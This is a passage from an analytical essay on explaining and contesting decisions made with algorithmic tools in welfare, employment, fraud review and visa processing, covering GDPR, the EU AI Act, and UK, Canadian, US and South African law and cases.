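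A review can have serious consequences even if the model never labels a claim as fraudulent. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals the department had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The reply is consistent with the trial, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023) points out that failing to respond to a review is enough to trigger a referral on suspicion of fraud. Under those rules, someone whose claim the model selected, and who missed the letter because they were in hospital, could be referred to the fraud team even if they had claimed the right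 amount.

The case for secrecy depends on what a dishonest claimant could do with the information. Suppose the invented benefits office has a model that flags claims with a bank account less than a month old and gives a higher score to people over 60. A fraudster who knew about the bank account rule could use an older account, so publishing it would make the model less effective. But he couldn't change his age, so disclosing that the model uses age would do little damage, and it would let outsiders ask whether the office has a good reason for using it. The department's argument for secrecy is weakest for characteristics such as age and nationality, which are among those its critics worry about most.

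The department could reply that organised gangs would steal the identities of people the model rates as low-risk. This is a reasonable concern for new claims, which a gang could make in any stolen name. It is a weaker concern for reviews of existing claims, where the name and age are already on record.

Most of what a claimant needs to know doesn't depend on the secret criteria. The department could tell everyone it reviews that a computer model helps select claims. It could also tell them which parts of their claim it is checking, what it has on file about their rent and savings, what to send, and whom to call if they need more time. Claimants find out what the department is checking anyway when it asks for their documents. If the department also selected some claims at random and said so, no one could infer from a letter that their claim had looked suspicious. This would protect the criteria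 and might spare honest people some worry.

DWP can also publish a model's results for different groups without revealing how the model works. It has already published a fairness assessment of its model for advances, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, and could do the same for the reviews before extending the trial. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, argues in Trendall (2026), *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, that departments have to be open about machine learning to secure public confidence. Someone outside the project would still need to check the criteria that remain secret, because claimants would be unable to see them and object.

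### What the caseworker needs in order to explain

Many people will ask a caseworker questions, whatever the letter contains. The caseworker may know little more than they do, like the Estonian consultant who kept predictions out of her meetings. Swedish caseworkers see a ranked list of ten factors, but one told evaluators that caseworkers sometimes cannot understand what "tilts the scale" when the answer is no.

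To answer the home-care worker, her caseworker needs to be able to correct the file and get a new score during the meeting. The caseworker also needs a sentence or two about the score, written by someone who knows the model, that she can repeat to clients. Without this, she may offer a plausible explanation of her own, such as that employers do not want people of 58, and the jobseeker will take it as the agency's official finding.

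The caseworker must also be free to give her own reasons. If the agency forbids her to change the template, as the Swedish service does, she has to sign an explanation that may not reflect her reasoning. The agency could add an empty field for her reasons and send the letter only once she has filled it in. This takes a few minutes per case, so the agency has to reduce caseloads or accept that staff will paste in the same sentence every time.

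The best time for this conversation is before the decision. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* notes that jobseekers could in principle contest a recommendation during the meeting. The caseworker could turn her screen around and ask, "Is anything here wrong or missing?" The woman would mention her licence, which might remove the flag. Caseworkers could ask this in every interview, including those with unflagged jobseekers, whose files may contain mistakes that hide a need for help.

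The Danish results are a reason for her to be careful when she discusses the risk itself. If she says only "People with your score often find it hard", the jobseeker is left to decide what follows from that, and some may give up. She could add what the two of them will do about it, starting with the interviews next week. She should also say that 59 of every 100 people with this score find work within the year.

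Staff in a fraud team may have to explain why a claim was selected without knowing the criteria themselves. Managers should tell staff that they won't know the criteria, and give them an honest answer to pass on, such as "I can't see why the system chose your claim, but I can tell you what I'm checking and what information I already have." An official who guesses at the reason may accuse someone of something that had no bearing on the selection.

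## The affected person's right to reasons and to a challenge

A claimant may want to object even when the official cannot explain why the system selected her claim. Whether anyone has to answer her depends on the law, and often on whether the law treats the decision as the tool's or the official's.

### What a challenge needs in order to work

If the home-care worker receives the agency's vague letter and wants to avoid the compulsory sessions, she needs notice that the agency used a tool and reasons specific enough to rebut, such as "no driving licence" instead of "mobility". She also needs access to her data, since the mistake may be in an entry that the letter doesn't mention.

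The decision then has to go to a reviewer who has the authority to depart from the tool's output and a duty to consider new evidence. A reviewer who runs the same file through the same software will get 0.41 again. The remedy also has to arrive in time to prevent the harm. If the sessions last eight weeks and the reply takes ten, she gains only a corrected file.

All five elements have to work for the same person. If each works for 80% of people with a good case, and failures are independent, only about 33% (0.8⁵) will get a wrong decision corrected in time. An agency that perfected only its letters would raise this to 41%.

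The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece about American welfare systems, gives an extreme example of a late remedy. Indiana's automated system cut off the benefits of Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed an appointment while in hospital, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

An agency can avoid such harm by continuing to pay until the reviewer has decided, which costs less if reviews are fast. Suppose 100 people challenge the loss of a benefit worth €400 a month, and 40 of them are right. If reviews take two months, the agency pays €48,000 to the 60 people who were not entitled to the benefit, and may not recover all of the money. If reviews take two weeks, it pays them about €12,000.

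The reviewer's incentives also matter. According to The Contrarian, Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, has used an AI programme called WISeR to screen certain treatments in six states since January 2026. Medicare pays the programme's contractors from the savings that their refusals produce. A contractor paid this way should not also review a patient's objection.

### How staff and the person affected can help each other

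A caseworker who sees hundreds of files can notice that the tool often goes wrong for recent immigrants. The home-care worker sees only her own file, but she knows the facts in it better than anyone. She also has more to lose from a wrong decision and can usually take it to a court or tribunal, which a caseworker who dislikes the tool generally can't do. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued despite warnings from its own staff, but it ended the same month the government conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato, who had received one of the debts.

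Staff and the people affected by decisions can each supply evidence that the other lacks. If a caseworker records "the record is wrong" as the reason for an override, and the agency gives the jobseeker a copy, the jobseeker can use it in an appeal. Successful appeals can also help staff. If 30 of an agency's last 40 successful appeals involved a driving licence missing from the record, staff who want a better registration form can show that the problem is real.

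The jobseeker may be challenging a decision the caseworker made herself. The caseworker then has a reason to defend it, and may write more guarded notes if she expects a lawyer to read them. A colleague who had no part in the decision should therefore review it, and managers should not hold it against the caseworker when an appeal succeeds, provided her decision was reasonable given the file she had.

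### What the GDPR gives the person affected

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, whether or not any decision is automated. For automated decisions that fall under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also requires the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Article 22(3) gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

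The GDPR allows solely automated decisions with serious effects if a contract requires them, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. Article 22(3) covers only decisions based on a contract or consent. A benefits office will usually rely on a law, which must contain its own "suitable measures" to protect people. One of the GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, lists a right to challenge among the safeguards, but the claimant may have to look for the procedure in national benefits law.

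*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the fullest ruling on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had used an automated assessment to rate her as unable to afford it. When she asked how the agency had reached its result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that it could not say more without revealing a trade secret. The information it sent her suggested, contrary to the assessment, that her credit was very good.

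A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of answers that earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

The Court of Justice requires the organisation to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of her data it used and how they led to the result. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't meet this standard. The organisation must still give an explanation when the calculation is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

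If this standard applied to the home-care worker, the agency's vague letter would probably fail it, and the more detailed one would come much closer to meeting it. Methods such as LIME might not meet the requirement to explain what the organisation "actually applied", because they describe a simpler model in place of the real one, although the court did not discuss them.

The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. This allows the authority to check an explanation that the customer cannot verify.

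Agencies usually hide their fraud criteria to stop people from cheating rather than to protect a trade secret. Article 23 of the GDPR lets legislators restrict the right of access for certain public purposes, but only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of the right. Such a law could justify not telling people that a new bank account raises a person's fraud score, but it would be harder to use it to justify refusing all explanation.

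CK's case also shows how long it can take to enforce these rights. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, and the judgment became final. The City of Vienna then refused to enforce it, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new. The European ruling came more than five years after the Austrian judgment, and the Vienna court still had to apply it. A jobseeker facing the same delay would have finished the compulsory sessions long before then.

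### When a member of staff formally decides

The rights in Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(3) apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Many scholars doubt that the right to an explanation will achieve much, because so many decisions don't meet this condition (*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) summarises the debate). The SCHUFA judgment extended the rights to scores on which the decision-maker draws strongly, but they still don't apply when a caseworker genuinely weighs the recommendation against other evidence.

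The home-care worker probably has a right to an explanation of the tool's logic if her caseworker follows every flag without reading the file, but she may not if the caseworker has thought about her case. She can't see which happened. To claim the right, she might need the agency's acceptance rate or average interview length, which she is unlikely to have.

One reply is that people need fewer special rights when a person really decides, because that person can give reasons and ordinary administrative law often requires them to do so. This is persuasive if the caseworker writes her own reasons, as in the agency's second letter, but much weaker if she signs a template or does not know how the tool reached its score.

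In either case, the woman can still obtain her data under Article 15 and have mistakes corrected under Article 16. The Court of Justice treated a credit profile generated by the company as personal data, so she can probably ask for her score of 0.41 as well. She would then see that her licence is missing, even if nobody has to explain how much that mattered.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that Article 22 should be read more broadly, so that the right to an explanation covers any evidence that helps people understand how a decision was made, not only the output of current explanation software. The paper also cites the GDPR's recital on using appropriate statistical procedures to minimise errors. A jobseeker could use this argument to ask how often the tool is wrong about people like her. If the tool is unreliable for home-care workers in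 general, that information would help her more than a list of factors.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR leaves out. It applies when an agency makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk tool, even if the tool did not decide alone. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the agency for a clear explanation of the tool's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

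This is closer to what the home-care worker needs than an account of the model alone, because "the main elements of the decision" should include her caseworker's own reasons. But Article 86 gives her only an explanation, not a reviewer or a delay to the first session. National or EU law can create exceptions, and the article does not apply where EU law already provides the same right.

The scope of the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act depends on Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes tools that help decide on essential public benefits and services or examine visa applications. It doesn't include tax audits, so a taxpayer selected for an audit by a model would probably not have this right.

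The date from which people can use the right is uncertain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules that classify the tools in Annex III as high-risk until 2 December 2027, but does not postpone Article 86. A claimant could argue that the right already applies, because Article 86 refers to tools "listed in Annex III" and anyone can already read the list. An agency could reply that no tool is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

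Article 111 strengthens the agency's position. Under this article, a high-risk tool already in use before the classification rules take effect falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their tools into line, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises organisations to plan for that date. If Article 111 also limits Article 86, a jobseeker assessed by a tool from 2024 could have to wait until 2030 for an explanation. The Act does not make clear whether it does, so a court may have to decide.

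### The British, Canadian and American rules

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It permits significant automated decisions more freely than the GDPR does, except where they use sensitive data such as health records, but it extends the safeguards to all significant automated decisions, including those of public agencies. People must receive information about the decision and be able to respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

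The safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". Whoever judges this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, so an official's quick signature should not be enough to avoid the safeguards. But if officials at the Department for Work and Pensions really decide each Universal Credit review themselves, claimants must still rely on ordinary benefit appeals.

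Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers tools that assist officials as well as tools that replace them. Federal departments must assess a tool's likely impact before using it, explain how and why they reached a decision, and tell people how they can challenge it. Because the directive is a government policy and not a statute, someone who receives a poor explanation may find it hard to enforce the directive directly, and will usually have to challenge the decision itself.

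In the United States, the constitutional right to due process can apply whether a person or a machine decides. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it stops their payments, because they may have nothing to live on while they wait for one. But in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court let the government stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. Judges now weigh three things: what the person stands to lose; how likely the existing procedure is to lead to a mistake, and how much a further safeguard would help; and what that safeguard would cost the government.

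The more often a tool is wrong, the stronger the argument for a hearing before any penalty. In the MiDAS cases that Michigan later reviewed, only 7% of fraud findings were correct, which makes that argument very strong. If an agency never measures how many of its tool's findings are correct, a judge has to guess the risk of error.

Some of the clearest cases come from home care. Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate hours of care to disabled people, and many lost hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order protecting the people who had sued, because the agency had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the new method. The Contrarian cites the state's defeat in an argument about due process, but the court did not decide the case on that ground. A federal court in Idaho did rule on due process in *K.W. v. Armstrong*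 (2016), and held that the state's formula for home-care budgets arbitrarily deprived people of support.

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 deals with a narrower problem. According to The Contrarian, it bars the government from cutting off someone's benefits because of a computer match until it has verified the match and let the person respond. Under such a rule, HMRC would have had to check its flight data and wait for parents' replies before it suspended any child benefit in 2025.

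| | Does it apply if staff genuinely decide? | What the person can learn | How the person can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(3) | No, although access to data remains | Which data the tool used, and how | Directly if the decision rests on a contract or consent; otherwise through the law that authorises it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for high-risk tools | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision | Article 86 adds no procedure |
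| UK Act of 2025 | No | Information about the decision | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| Canadian directive | Yes | How and why the department decided | Existing routes, which the department must explain |
| US due process | Yes | Notice with reasons | A hearing, sometimes before the loss |

### South Africa's relief grant

The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to people in South Africa with almost no income. Gaffley, a legal scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, writes that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications. The system compared applicants' details with government databases and checked their bank accounts. In many cases, the regulations treated the automated result as final.

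The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022, although the government had estimated the target group at 18.3 million. The fall doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, because some of the people who lost the grant may have had other income. But many mistakes were likely, because the databases were out of date and could show an unemployed person as employed, and the bank check could treat any deposit as income.

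Suppose a woman with no earnings borrows R500 from her sister, and the bank check counts the loan as income. The system refuses her application, and she is notified. To challenge the reason for the refusal, she has to know which deposit caused it, and someone has to accept her explanation that it was a loan. If the appeal only repeats the check, it will count the same R500 as income again. Gaffley reports that appeals were also online-only, so a person who struggled to apply without a smartphone would struggle again to appeal.

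The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025, the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected applicants' rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and by August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case.

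The organisations could challenge the rules for everyone, which an individual appeal over one deposit could not have done. But the institute began its case in July 2023, more than a year after the regulations, and the litigation was still going three years later. In South African law, an appeal normally suspends the order being appealed, so winning in the High Court may not restore anybody's grant while an appeal is pending.

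Gaffley does not conclude that automated checks are inherently unlawful. The agency could keep the bank check as a reason to ask a question. It could write to the woman, "We found a deposit of R500 on 3 May. Was this income?" It could then pay the grant unless her answer or further evidence showed that the deposit was income.

### Canada's visa triage

Canada has published far more about its tool for sorting visitor visa applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the government's assessment and an expert review of the tool with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

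The tool sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer screens every application for other grounds of refusal and makes the final decision. Officers don't learn the tool's rules or see its analysis, which the government presents as a way to protect their independence. The model is a decision tree, which the expert reviewers praised for its transparency. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the immigration department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

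Much of this is good practice, and hiding the analysis should reduce automation bias. But an officer who hasn't seen the analysis doesn't know what part the tool played, and so cannot tell a refused applicant. The department would have to get that part of the explanation from whoever runs the tool.

The official assessment gives applicants little help. Of its 65 questions about risk, only nine require a written explanation. It mentions bias tests and records of overrides, but many of the documents are not public. It rates the tool's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", because the tool can only sort applications or speed up approvals.

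The applicants were trying to understand refusals and delays. One person described a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour stop on the way to Japan. The friend had reported C$1,500 for the stay, but was refused on the grounds that his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". He could not tell how much would have been sufficient, or whether the officer had misunderstood the purpose of his trip, so the explanation gave him little he could rebut.

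People on the forum filled such gaps by comparing cases, discussing whether property at home, a US visa or a particular nationality would help. Das and colleagues point out that this advice works best for people with typical applications, and that wrong theories may lead applicants to present themselves in ways that cause more checks and delays.

The study has clear limits as evidence about the tool. Only about 160 of the roughly 3,200 posts (around 5%) fell into the three groups that specifically concerned visitor visas. Reddit posters are not typical of all applicants, and people who were approved quickly have little reason to post. Officers made the refusal decisions, so the posts cannot show that the tool contributed to any of them. The generic wording may also come from refusal templates, which lawyers had already criticised in connection with Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that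 summarises applications.

Delay raises a different legal problem, because a right to contest a "decision" is of little use to an applicant who is still waiting for one. Posters described processing times rising from about 210 days to more than 390. If the tool mistakenly sorts a straightforward application into a complex group, the applicant may miss a wedding or a birth even though nobody has refused the application. The department could help by telling people which group their application is in and letting them ask for a second look after a set time.

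### Why few appeals do not prove accuracy

Few published figures show how many people challenge tool-assisted decisions or how many succeed. Gaffley gives no number of appeals for the South African grant, and Das and colleagues do not count challenges to visa refusals. HMRC found that 59% of suspended child benefit claimants were eligible, but it was following up all the suspensions, including undisputed ones, so this is not an appeal success rate.

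Even good appeal figures would not measure how accurate the decisions were. Suppose two agencies each refuse 1,000 people, and reviewers correct every wrong refusal that someone challenges. The agency with fewer corrections could still have made more wrong refusals if a smaller share of the people it wrongly refused challenged the decision.

| | Careful agency | Careless agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 40 | 300 |
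| Wrong refusals that people challenge | 30 (75%) | 30 (10%) |
| Right refusals that people challenge | 14 | 14 |
| Successful challenges | 30 of 44 (68%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 10 | 270 |

A careful agency and a careless one can both truthfully report that reviewers overturned only 3% of refusals, because people refused by the careless agency rarely challenge the decision. Its letters may be vague, or its appeal form may be hard to find.

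People may have sensible reasons to accept a wrong decision. If an appeal over one month of the South African grant has a 10% chance of success, it is worth R37 on average, which may be less than the cost of getting online. One Canadian poster, whose parents had been refused visas, wanted them with her for the birth of her child. She asked whether to apply for another type of visa or wait, because she feared a second refusal would hurt their chances later. Applicants on the forum mostly asked how to strengthen the next application and seldom disputed the refusal.

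The success rate of appeals is ambiguous too. It may be high because the original decisions were poor, because only people with strong cases appealed, or because appellants brought evidence the agency had never seen. It may be low because the decisions were sound or because reviewers defer to the tool.

An agency can distinguish the two cases in the table by having independent staff recheck a random sample of refusals. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about eight mistakes at the careful agency and 60 at the careless one. They should also sample people who received no refusal, such as the jobseekers the invented agency's tool misses, because they have no letter to appeal against and so do not appear in any count of challenges.
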